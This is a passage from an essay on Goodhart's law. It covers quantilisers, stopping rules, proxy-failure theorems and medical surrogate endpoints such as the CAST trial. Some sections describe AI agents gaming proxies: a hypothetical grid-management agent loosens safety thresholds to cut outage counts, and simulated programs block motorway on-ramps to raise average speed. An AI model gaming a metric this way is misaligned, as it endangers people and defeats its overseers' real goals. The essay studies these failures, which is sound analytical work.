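Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated control tasks, using human demonstrations as the base. They beat agents trained to maximise the proxy on all three tasks, but beat plain imitation of the demonstrations on only one. In that task, where a one-legged robot hops forward, picking from the top 1 per cent was substantially better than imitation. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, a car on a hill and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game.

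Repeated choices weaken the protection further. If a harmful outcome needs ten particular choices in a row, and each comes from the top tenth, the sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that quantilisers handle badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that it is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from, and that lowering q seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the method fails, possibly suddenly. Trust in a base distribution also depends on past conditions. If ordinary behaviour becomes more harmful, k rises and the guarantee weakens, even if the scores look the same.

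### Knowing when to stop

Another way to limit pressure is to raise the proxy step by step and stop before the goal starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out when to stop in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent moves around. The goal rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the paper's experiments.

Their explanation is geometric. Each way of behaving is a point whose coordinates give how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the goal each correspond to a direction in this space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the goal. But the path eventually hits a face and has to turn along it, which may lower the goal while the proxy still rises. As in the example with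 M² + G² capped at 25, the limits on what is possible, rather than the correlation, then determine whether the goal rises or falls.

The stopping rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's. A step can lower the goal only if it makes an angle of more than 90° with the goal's direction. Since the proxy's direction is within θ of the goal's, such a step makes an angle of more than 90° − θ with the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises at less than sin θ times its fastest possible rate. The rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below that level, which is half the fastest rate if θ is 30°.

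The rule guarantees that the value of the true goal never falls along the path, as long as that goal lies within the angle θ. If the proxy's rate of gain declines steadily, as it does on the steepest route upwards, the stopping point also has the best worst-case result of any point on the path. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true goal.

However, stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because the rule has to allow for every goal within the angle, and for most of them continuing would have helped. The rule makes most sense where a fall in reward would be much worse than a missed gain.

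The protection also depends on θ being at least as large as the true angle. If θ is smaller, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the data behind the proxy or from expert judgements of the goal. That estimate can go out of date if the goal comes to depend on different things, and the change wouldn't show in the proxy's rate of gain.

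Optimisation can resume after a stop if someone can measure the goal again in the new range. Gao and colleagues calculate, but did not test, the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh judgements at regular intervals, with the same total distance d divided into k rounds. The final gold score would be βd log k higher than without retraining, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. In the formula, retraining offsets only the decline governed by β, so the shortfall from ordinary noise would remain.

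## What happens to the things a measure leaves out?

Often nobody can measure the whole of a goal, because only some of its parts are easy to count. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the other parts when someone maximises a proxy that ignores them.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters to the goal. More of any feature is better, and each has a minimum value. Providing each feature uses resources, which are limited in total. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises when any of those rises. The optimiser can change the state in any way that ends with the proxy as high as the resources allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had AI systems with incomplete instructions in mind, but the mathematics applies equally to a school or a government.

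### Why uncounted features fall to their floors

Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles at a state where the proxy is as high as possible, every uncounted feature is at its floor. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum but some uncounted feature is still above its floor.
2. Lower that feature slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on that feature.
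3. Total cost falls, because every feature costs something, so there is now a little money to spare.
4. Spend it on a counted feature. Costs change smoothly, so some small increase is affordable.
5. The proxy is now above its supposed maximum, which is impossible. So no uncounted feature can have been above its floor.

Nobody has to dislike the uncounted features for this to happen. They fall because they use resources that could raise the proxy.

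The third step makes the strong assumption that cutting an uncounted feature always frees resources for a counted one. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. Its members stop caring whether their papers are significant and send journals many variations on one paper. But if journals rejected insignificant papers, cutting significance would make publications harder to get, and the proof would fail at the third step. The theorem therefore applies to uncounted features that compete with the counted ones for resources, but not to those that help produce them.

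### An example with two features

Neth, a philosopher, illustrates the theorem with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The goal is G = x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best plan splits the budget equally, which gives x = y = 3.32 and a goal value of 6.64.

Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising it drives y to zero. Since 2^0 = 1, that leaves 19 for happiness, so x, and therefore the goal, reaches log₂ 19, or about 4.25. This is worse than starting at (3, 3), where the goal is 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4.

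The theorem describes only the end point. One possible route from (3, 3) is to spend the unused part of the budget first and cut beauty afterwards:

| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | Goal (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The goal rises and then falls, as in the extremal failures of the previous section. The optimiser gives up even the last unit of beauty to gain only 0.08 of a unit of happiness, because beauty has no weight in the proxy.

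### Neth's argument

Neth calls this pattern "proxy failure", a term from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), and builds a general argument on it:

1. Maximising the proxy drives all uncounted features to their floors.
2. It is bad if all uncounted features are at their floors.
3. Therefore, maximising the proxy is bad.

The theorem supplies the first premise. The second needs a separate argument, because reaching the floors might be harmless, or the gains in the counted features might make up for the losses.

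Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising any incomplete proxy pushes the goal below any given level, provided that the floor of an uncounted feature is low enough and that a condition Neth calls Compactness holds. Compactness requires that, for every level of the goal, the set of states that are within the resource limits and reach at least that level, ignoring the floors, is bounded and includes its own edges. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach states that are either beyond the resource limits or bad.

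Neth thinks Compactness is too weak, because real floors may not be low enough. His example satisfies the condition, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) and maximises x still gains a little, because beauty can't fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −1, x would end at 4.29 and the goal at 3.29, so the same person would be worse off.

He also thinks it is too strong, because it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we measure the goal as 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks every state exactly as x + y does, so maximising happiness still makes things worse for someone who starts at (3, 3). But every state now scores above zero, so the set of feasible states that score at least zero has no lower boundary, and Compactness fails. Compactness therefore can't be what explains proxy failure.

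Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state where the goal is as high as possible, at least one uncounted feature is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some uncounted feature is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today.

If Minimal Balance holds, the proxy's maximum can't be the best possible state, but maximising the proxy could still be worth doing. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy is worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever we start, because the best state has plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds if we start at (3, 3) but not if we start at (2, 2).

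The second premise is now much more precise, but Actual Balance assumes most of what the argument needs. To know that it holds, we have to know that no amount of the counted features could make up for losing the uncounted one. For some features this is easy to believe. Few people would accept a department whose papers were all worthless, however many it published. For other features, supporters and critics of a target disagree about whether this is true.

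### When the starting point is bad

Neth motivates Actual Balance with Chesterton's Fence, the advice not to remove a fence until you know why someone put it there. If existing arrangements exist for reasons, the current mix of features is probably at least tolerable.

This presumption is weak for a badly run institution. Suppose teachers at a school rarely turn up, and inspectors begin to judge the school by reading scores alone. Music lessons might disappear, but the pupils could still be much better off if the teachers started coming to work. Actual Balance fails here, as it does at (2, 2), where less than half the budget is in use, because pursuing the proxy does good by putting idle resources to use.

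A bad starting point is a reason to use the proxy but not to maximise it, because maximising it can waste most of the possible gain. From (2, 2), spending the unused budget on happiness takes the state to (4, 2) and raises the goal by 2, to 6. Cutting beauty after that lowers the goal to 4.25, leaving a net gain of only 0.25.

Maximising a proxy can also do harm when Actual Balance fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content to users, whose four features are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The goal is the sum of the features, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that no feature can fall below zero and that all four start at 4, for a goal of 16. If only diversity fell to zero, the other three could rise to 5.77 each, for a goal of 17.3. The same is true of well-being, so Actual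 Balance fails. But maximising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement drives both diversity and well-being to zero. Revenue and engagement then reach 7.07 each, and the goal falls from 16 to 14.1. Actual Balance applies to the features one at a time, so it can fail even when losing several together does harm.

### Measuring the loss

Neth defines two measures of how much a proxy costs:

- Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible value of the goal minus its value at the proxy's maximum.
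- Actual proxy loss is today's value of the goal minus its value at the proxy's maximum.

In the two-feature example, the ideal loss is about 2.4 from any starting point. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3), while starting from (2, 2) gives a gain of 0.25.

The ideal loss helps to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. If finding out and maximising the true goal takes resources worth c, in the same units as the goal, doing so beats maximising the proxy whenever c is less than the ideal loss. But leaving things alone is also an option. From (3, 3), the true goal can rise only from 6 to 6.64, so pursuing it is worse than doing nothing if c is more than 0.64, even though it beats maximising the proxy as long as c is below 2.4.

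### Changing the proxy

One remedy is to replace the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as:

(increase in the goal per extra unit of the feature) / (increase in cost per extra unit of the feature)

At (4, 2), an extra bit of happiness costs four times as much as an extra bit of beauty, since 2^4 is four times 2^2. This makes beauty four times as sensitive, so a manager who had been counting happiness should start counting beauty. The state converges to the best one possible if the proxy always covers the most and least sensitive features, everything else stays fixed, the goal has diminishing returns, and costs do not fall as features increase.

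They also prove a weaker result that doesn't require the uncounted features to stay fixed. If the proxy covers the most sensitive features, small improvements in it also improve the goal. The result requires an optimiser that wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy. An optimiser that can waste resources might destroy much of an uncounted feature for a tiny gain in a counted one. In that case, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately.

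Neth objects that this remedy requires someone to be able to measure every feature and know how much each contributes to the goal, and people use a proxy because they lack that knowledge. The objection is decisive for features that nobody can measure, but weaker for those that are only expensive to measure. A city could survey its residents thoroughly every five years and use cheaper indicators in between, as long as pursuing those indicators didn't change the city much in that time.

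### Using several proxies

A second remedy is to count more features. In the recommendation example, with no feature allowed below zero, the final value of the goal depends on how many features the proxy adds together:

| Features counted | Goal at the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20 |

Adding a feature to the measure helps, but any feature still left out falls to zero. Neth likewise points out that, in general, every proxy in a set can omit whatever nobody knows how to measure.

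Counting every feature isn't always enough either, because the proxy may still trade them off wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every feature that matters. Maximizing such a proxy leads to an efficient state, where no feature can rise without another falling. But they prove that every efficient state, however bad, maximizes some proxy of this kind. Their example is a restaurant run by an AI agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, the agent buys the cheapest ingredients and gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

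The theorem shows that such proxies exist, not that people are likely to choose one. In Neth's example, the weights have to be badly wrong to do as much harm as leaving beauty out. The proxy 4x + y, which overweights happiness fourfold, is highest at (4, 2), where the goal's value is still 6. The weight on happiness has to reach 19 before beauty falls to zero.

Small errors matter more when the proxy ignores diminishing returns. Suppose the goal is √x + √y and the budget is x + y ≤ 8. The best state is (4, 4), where the goal is 4. A proxy of 1.01x + y weights both features almost equally, but its maximum is at (8, 0), where the goal is only 2.83. Counting an extra feature therefore helps most when we also know how quickly its returns diminish.

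### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's least demanding remedy is to pursue the best available proxy, stop if progress toward the goal starts to reverse, and then look for a better proxy. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule for machine learning is similar, but it relies on a bound on how far the proxy can differ from the goal. Neth's version requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse.

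Even this can be hard to judge. Harm may take years to appear, and by then the neglected feature may be hard to restore. The goal may also fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy. If a natural disaster strikes while a government is pursuing economic growth, welfare falls, but stopping the growth policy might make matters worse. Good luck elsewhere could also hide the damage a policy is doing. So the remedy also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the proxy.

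### Effective altruism and cost-benefit analysis

Neth thinks proxy failure creates a dilemma for anyone who applies decision theory, because a function that captures everything of value is too complicated to write down and a simpler one leaves things out. Having consistent preferences doesn't solve the problem, because someone can consistently prefer terrible things. He concludes that decision procedures which maximise some measure of good outcomes are often self-defeating in the long run. His examples are cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.

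He is right that both rely on proxies, but the theorem applies only to an optimiser that can keep moving resources from uncounted features to counted ones. A transport department deciding whether to build one bridge has only a few options, and a donor who picks the charity with the lowest cost per life saved has very little control over the other things people value. Neither is likely to reduce any uncounted feature to its minimum.

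Leaving something out of a metric is more dangerous when many decisions use that metric. If a hundred bridge projects all ignore the same wetland, together they could destroy it, even though each takes only a small part. The risk is therefore much greater when a metric guides most of a government's or movement's spending than when it guides a single decision.

Michael Nielsen observes in his notes on effective altruism that the movement's usual definitions are inherently maximising, but that many of its members advocate backing away from this. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent funder within the movement, also warned of the dangers of maximising in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). He thought that members mostly stayed out of trouble because of their own good judgement, not because of the movement's core ideas. If he is right, Neth's argument counts against the movement's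 stated principle more than against its current practice.

### How close do real optimisers get?

The best reply to Neth is that his conclusion concerns the long run, and real optimisers usually stop well before then because they run out of money, meet opposition or change their minds. Neth accepts that the theorem doesn't show how soon harm appears, though he thinks it would be foolish to count on never seeing it.

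His own example gives the reply some support. On the route in the table above, x can rise from 3 to at most 4.25. When x reaches 4, the optimiser has made 80 per cent of the possible gain in the proxy and the goal is no lower than at the start, so all the net harm comes in the last 20 per cent.

But that depends on the optimiser using the spare budget first. Suppose it instead moves in a straight line from (3, 3) to the proxy's maximum, cutting beauty all the way. The goal then falls from the first step, reaching 4.6 when x is 4. A real organisation might well take this route if cutting something nobody measures is easier than finding waste.

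The reply is also weaker for more capable optimisers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a hypothetical AI agent that manages the software for an energy grid and has to keep the number of outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less competent agent would probably never get such a change accepted.

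In simulations, programs have already optimised proxies far enough to do serious harm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained programs on proxies that tracked the goal well under ordinary behaviour. One program controlled some of the cars on a motorway, where the proxy was average speed and the goal was shorter journeys for everyone. The program learned to block the on-ramps with its cars, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy omitted the political downsides of restrictions. In a diabetes simulation, it put too much weight on the cost of insulin and too little on the patient's health.

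Laidlaw and colleagues also trained programs with a penalty for reaching situations, or taking actions, that were rare under ordinary behaviour. The table gives the median score on the true goal, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Simulation | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy maximised | Proxy with penalty | True goal maximised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
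| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Maximising the proxy did much worse than ordinary behaviour in all three cases, so the actual proxy loss was large. With the penalty, the programs beat ordinary behaviour every time. They came close to the best achievable result in traffic and diabetes, but gained little in the pandemic.

The penalty comes from a guarantee that holds as long as the program does nothing that never happens under ordinary behaviour. Let r be the correlation between proxy and goal under ordinary behaviour, and let D be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the program's behaviour has moved from it. If both gains are in standard deviations, then:

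gain in goal ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)D)) / r

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and D = 1, the goal must rise by at least 0.5. If D is 4 instead, the bound drops to −0.25, so the goal might fall.

Using the guarantee requires knowing r, which means measuring the goal in at least a sample of ordinary cases. The results in the table required even more knowledge. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that did best on the true goal. Someone who could see only the proxy could not make that choice.

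## When does improving the measure fail to improve the outcome?

A low thermometer reading is good evidence that a patient has no infection, but it is no evidence if a nurse has just dipped the thermometer in cold water. This is a simple case of causal failure, because the cold water changes the reading but not the patient's health.

Regressional and extremal failures can affect someone who only selects among existing options, but causal failure requires an intervention. A hospital is selecting if it sends home the patients with the lowest temperatures. It will make some mistakes, but those patients will on the whole be healthier than the ones it keeps. The hospital is intervening if it gives everyone paracetamol to lower their temperatures, which leaves them just as infected as before.

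In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the first hospital relies on E[G given M = m], the average of the goal among cases where the proxy happens to be m. The second hospital would need E[G given do(M = m)], the average of the goal if someone sets the proxy to m. Ordinary data are enough to estimate the first average directly, but estimating the second takes an experiment or some knowledge of what causes what.

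### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by where the intervention happens. In the diagrams below, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

- Measure: goal → **measure**
- Intermediate step: goal → **intermediate step** → measure
- Shared cause: goal ← **shared cause** → measure

When someone acts on the measure itself, it doesn't matter how the measure was connected to the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes pupils' grades, which teaches the pupils nothing. If the teacher changes only some grades, the grades as a whole become less informative but not useless.

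An infection raises body temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. Paracetamol acts on the intermediate step by lowering the temperature, but it doesn't treat the infection. The thermometer still measures temperature accurately, but its reading is now a poor guide to the infection.

Two measures can correlate because they share a cause. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two tests whose scores correlate partly because both depend on a general skill at taking tests. Suppose each score is that skill plus an independent error, and that skill and error have equal variance. The correlation between the scores is then 0.5. If a teacher trains every pupil to the same level of skill, the correlation drops to zero. The training can still be worthwhile, because scores on both tests may well have risen. But one score no longer helps to predict the other, so further decisions based on it may do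 no good.

Improving a measure can also fail to improve the outcome when the two share a cause. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) gives the example of pregnant women with HIV. Women with fewer CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. This is because the amount of virus in the mother's blood affects both her CD4 count and the risk of transmission. A drug that boosted CD4 cells late in pregnancy would improve the count without protecting the baby. A drug that greatly reduced the virus would be a much better candidate, since it would act on the shared cause.

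Manheim and Garrabrant think causal failure can occur without a mistake about how the world works. Someone might use an accurate model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind and make the model wrong. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz traces every Goodhart failure to a mistaken belief about causes, including beliefs about the effects of one's own actions. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Mateusz counts something as a failure only if the person would have acted differently with better knowledge, so a builder who foresaw the slower wind and built anyway has not failed.

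### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Medicine offers the best evidence on causal failure, because researchers can change a marker in one group of patients, leave it alone in another and compare death rates. A *surrogate endpoint* is a marker that researchers measure in a trial in place of how patients feel, function or survive.

In the 1980s, many doctors treated irregular heartbeats as a surrogate for the risk of sudden death. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many survivors have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. Doctors had reason to suppress these beats because survivors who had them were more likely to die suddenly, and there was a plausible mechanism. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains that an extra beat occurs before the ventricle has filled, so the heart pumps too little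 blood, and that extra beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill within minutes. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats well. According to Fleming and Powers, more than a quarter of a million Americans a year took them after heart attacks.

Nobody had shown that the drugs prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they and a third drug, moricizine, did so. The patients, whose average age was 61, had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and mild symptoms or none.

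In the trial, doctors first gave each patient one or more of the drugs to see whether any suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and found a drug that suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them, or 75 per cent. The researchers then randomly assigned only these patients to the drug or a placebo. Limiting the comparison to people whose marker had already improved on a drug should have given the drugs their best chance of success.

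After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives a relative risk of 2.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. For deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests together, the relative risk was 3.6. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch also reports, was slightly higher:

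| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

If extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, that would explain why suppressing them didn't improve survival, but not why more patients died. The drugs must then have caused the extra deaths in some other way, and the final analysis could not identify the mechanism. CAST measured only the drugs' total effect, so suppressing the beats may have helped a little, with the drugs' other effects outweighing this benefit.

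The preliminary report therefore advised against both drugs for patients like those in the trial, even though they "may be effective initially in suppressing ventricular arrhythmia", and left open whether the result applied to anyone else. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) goes further, advising doctors to abandon any treatment designed solely to suppress these arrhythmias. That is a sensible rule for practice, since no trial had shown that such treatment saved lives, but results for two drugs can't establish that every way of suppressing these arrhythmias is useless. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors also apply the result too broadly, often withholding flecainide from patients with quite different heart conditions, which CAST did not study.

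### How a better marker can go with more deaths

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the name "surrogate paradox" to cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. Other papers use a looser definition, in which better values of the surrogate need only be associated with better outcomes.

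A harmful effect that bypasses the marker is enough to produce the paradox. Suppose a marker is either good or bad, and a good marker lowers a patient's risk of dying from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. A drug gives many more patients a good marker, but its toxicity adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a good marker | 500 | 900 |
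| Risk of death with a good marker | 4% | 8% |
| Risk of death with a bad marker | 10% | 14% |
| Deaths | 70 | 86 |

The drug improves the marker in 400 patients and lowers their risk of death by 6 percentage points, which prevents 24 deaths. Its toxic effect causes 40 deaths, for a net increase of 16. The drug does net harm whenever the toxic effect adds more than 2.4 percentage points to the risk of death.

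We cannot detect this from the correlation between marker and survival. Patients with a good marker are less likely to die in each group, and in the two groups combined (6.6 per cent against 10.7). A doctor who saw only treated patients might reasonably conclude that the drug was saving those whose markers had improved.

There are other routes to the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for anyone thinking of relying on a surrogate:

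1. Might the treatment harm patients directly, without going through the surrogate?
2. Might something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together?
3. Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

A measure can improve on average without improving the outcome if it improves only in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. This is easy to overlook. Suppose a drug improves a marker in 80 patients whose survival doesn't depend on it and worsens it in 20 whose survival does. The marker improves on average, and improving it in everyone would raise average survival, but the drug harms the 20 and helps no one.

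A treatment can also help in ways that a surrogate doesn't measure, so relying on the surrogate may lead researchers to reject a good treatment. Fleming and Powers describe a trial of interferon gamma for children with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder. The researchers seriously considered judging the drug by how well the children's cells killed bacteria. The drug had no detectable effect on that measure, but it cut serious infections by 70 per cent. In a Swedish trial of whooping cough vaccines, one vaccine produced a stronger response than another on two leading antibody measures but prevented 58 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent for the other. The more effective vaccine probably worked partly through immune responses to two other components, which those measures didn't capture.

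### What a valid surrogate needs

In April 1989, four months before the first CAST results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, calls a marker a surrogate only if a test for whether treatment affects the marker is also a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. He turned this into two main conditions. Let λ be the rate at which patients die (or have some other event) at time t, S the history of the marker up to then, and x the treatment:

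1. λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S)
2. λ(t; S) ≠ λ(t)

The first condition means that once we know a patient's marker history, also knowing their treatment doesn't help us predict their risk. The second means the marker helps predict the outcome. Prentice also had to exclude cases in which a treatment changes the marker in ways that exactly cancel out.

Correlation meets only the second condition. In the example above, treated patients with a good marker die twice as often as untreated patients with a good marker, so the first condition fails. Whether a measure is a valid surrogate also depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, which can prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure.

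Even when the first condition holds, a treatment that raises the average marker can do harm. Suppose the risk of death is 10 per cent at a marker value of 0, 2 per cent at 1 and 1 per cent at 10, whatever the treatment. Untreated patients all have a value of 1. A drug lowers the value to 0 in 80 per cent of patients and raises it to 10 in the rest. The average marker doubles, but deaths rise from 2 per cent to 8.2 per cent. Under Prentice's definition, a difference in the marker implies a difference in the outcome, but that difference can be in either direction.

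*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox:

- Higher values of the marker go with better outcomes.
- The treatment makes it at least as likely that a patient's marker will exceed any given level.
- At each value of the marker, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The drug in the last example fails the second condition, and the toxic drug fails the third. The third condition is the hardest to check because it requires data on the true outcome under the treatment being evaluated, and a surrogate is supposed to make those data unnecessary.

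Prentice's first condition is also difficult to check in a real trial. Patients who reach a good marker value on a placebo may be naturally healthier than those who needed a drug to reach it, so comparing the two groups at the same marker value is no longer fair. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* similarly distinguishes holding the marker constant in an analysis from controlling it in an experiment. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates. He cited a large trial in which patients had better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the control group, but without the expected reduction in deaths from coronary heart disease.

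Some surrogates have nevertheless proved reliable. Fleming and Powers list blood pressure as a validated surrogate for several classes of drugs that lower it. If patients benefit from all of these classes, that is stronger evidence than a correlation or a success with a single drug. The classes work in different ways and have different side effects, so the likeliest explanation for the shared benefit is the lower blood pressure. Even so, they would rely on the surrogate only for drugs whose other risks are known to be acceptable.

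It is hard to pick reliable surrogates by correlation, as cholesterol shows. People with less LDL cholesterol or more HDL cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks. Trials use lower LDL as a surrogate for fewer heart attacks, but raising HDL has not consistently reduced the risk of heart attacks, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025).

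### Why trials use surrogates anyway

Trials that use surrogates can be shorter, smaller and cheaper than trials that wait for deaths. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* that between 17 and 78 per cent of trials use a surrogate as a main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. Ayupova and colleagues cite a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figure that 45 per cent of the new drugs it approved between 2010 and 2012 relied on validated surrogates.

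The FDA can also approve a drug for a serious disease early if it improves a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and require further studies. It did this in 2023 for lecanemab, which clears amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Mateusz uses these plaques as an example of something that may be only a symptom, in which case removing them might not help the patient. But lecanemab received full approval after further data, so it isn't a clear case of causal failure.

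Small, short trials are bad at detecting harms that a treatment causes through paths that bypass the measure. Manyara and colleagues warn that such trials give too little information about harms. A short trial of encainide that counted only extra heartbeats would have looked successful.

Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, estimated how much a surrogate can help in trials of cancer screening. They simulated trials, taking most of the trial sizes, cancer rates and death rates from 39 real ones. The surrogate was the number of people diagnosed with advanced cancer, and the true outcome was deaths from that cancer. In the main simulations, the surrogate was perfect, meaning that screening saved lives only by catching cancers before they were advanced. Trials detected the effect on advanced cancer 76 per cent of the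 time and the effect on deaths only 37 per cent of the time. A trial would need roughly 2.7 times as many people to raise its chance of detecting an effect on deaths from 37 to 76 per cent.

The advantage varied greatly between cancers. The last column below uses the simulation's death rates to work out how many deaths screening would prevent if it cut advanced cases by 20 per cent:

| Cancer | Chance of detecting effect on deaths | Chance of detecting effect on advanced stage | Fall in deaths if advanced cases fall by 20% |
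|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 58% | 68% | 17% |
| Prostate | 68% | 94% | 12% |
| Ovary | 47% | 80% | 11% |
| Bowel | 38% | 76% | 11% |
| Breast | 24% | 74% | 10% |
| Liver | 4% | 56% | 1% |

Early liver cancer is almost as deadly as advanced liver cancer in the simulation, so finding it earlier saves few lives. The surrogate is still perfect in the researchers' sense, but a significant result on it would represent very little benefit to patients.

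These figures also show how a trial can find a significant effect on a surrogate but not on deaths, even when nothing is wrong with the surrogate. Since 76 per cent of the trials detected the effect on advanced stage and only 37 per cent detected the effect on deaths, at least 39 per cent must have detected the first and missed the second, even though screening saved lives in all of them. Sasieni and colleagues apply this to a British trial of ovarian cancer screening, often cited as proof that advanced stage is a poor surrogate, which found fewer stage IV cancers (the most advanced stage) but no reduction in deaths. A trial is strong evidence against the surrogate only if it is large enough to rule out the reduction in deaths that the change in stage predicts.

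The same result is no evidence that the surrogate works, either. Sasieni and colleagues also simulated an invalid surrogate, where screening found cancers earlier but didn't change the patients' death rate. Because the effect on stage was the same, trials would have found a significant effect on the surrogate about as often as before, and every such finding would have been misleading.

Checking whether trials with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on deaths doesn't help much either. The average correlation across trials was 0.61 for the perfect surrogate and 0.41 for the invalid one, but the invalid surrogate for lung cancer had a higher correlation (0.67) than the perfect one for breast cancer (0.58). An invalid surrogate can correlate with deaths because of chance differences between the groups. If the control group happens to include more people with advanced cancer,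 it will also have more deaths, and screening will seem to have improved both. Sasieni and colleagues therefore recommend testing each causal step separately, such as by checking whether the cancers that a new test can detect are less deadly when doctors find them early.

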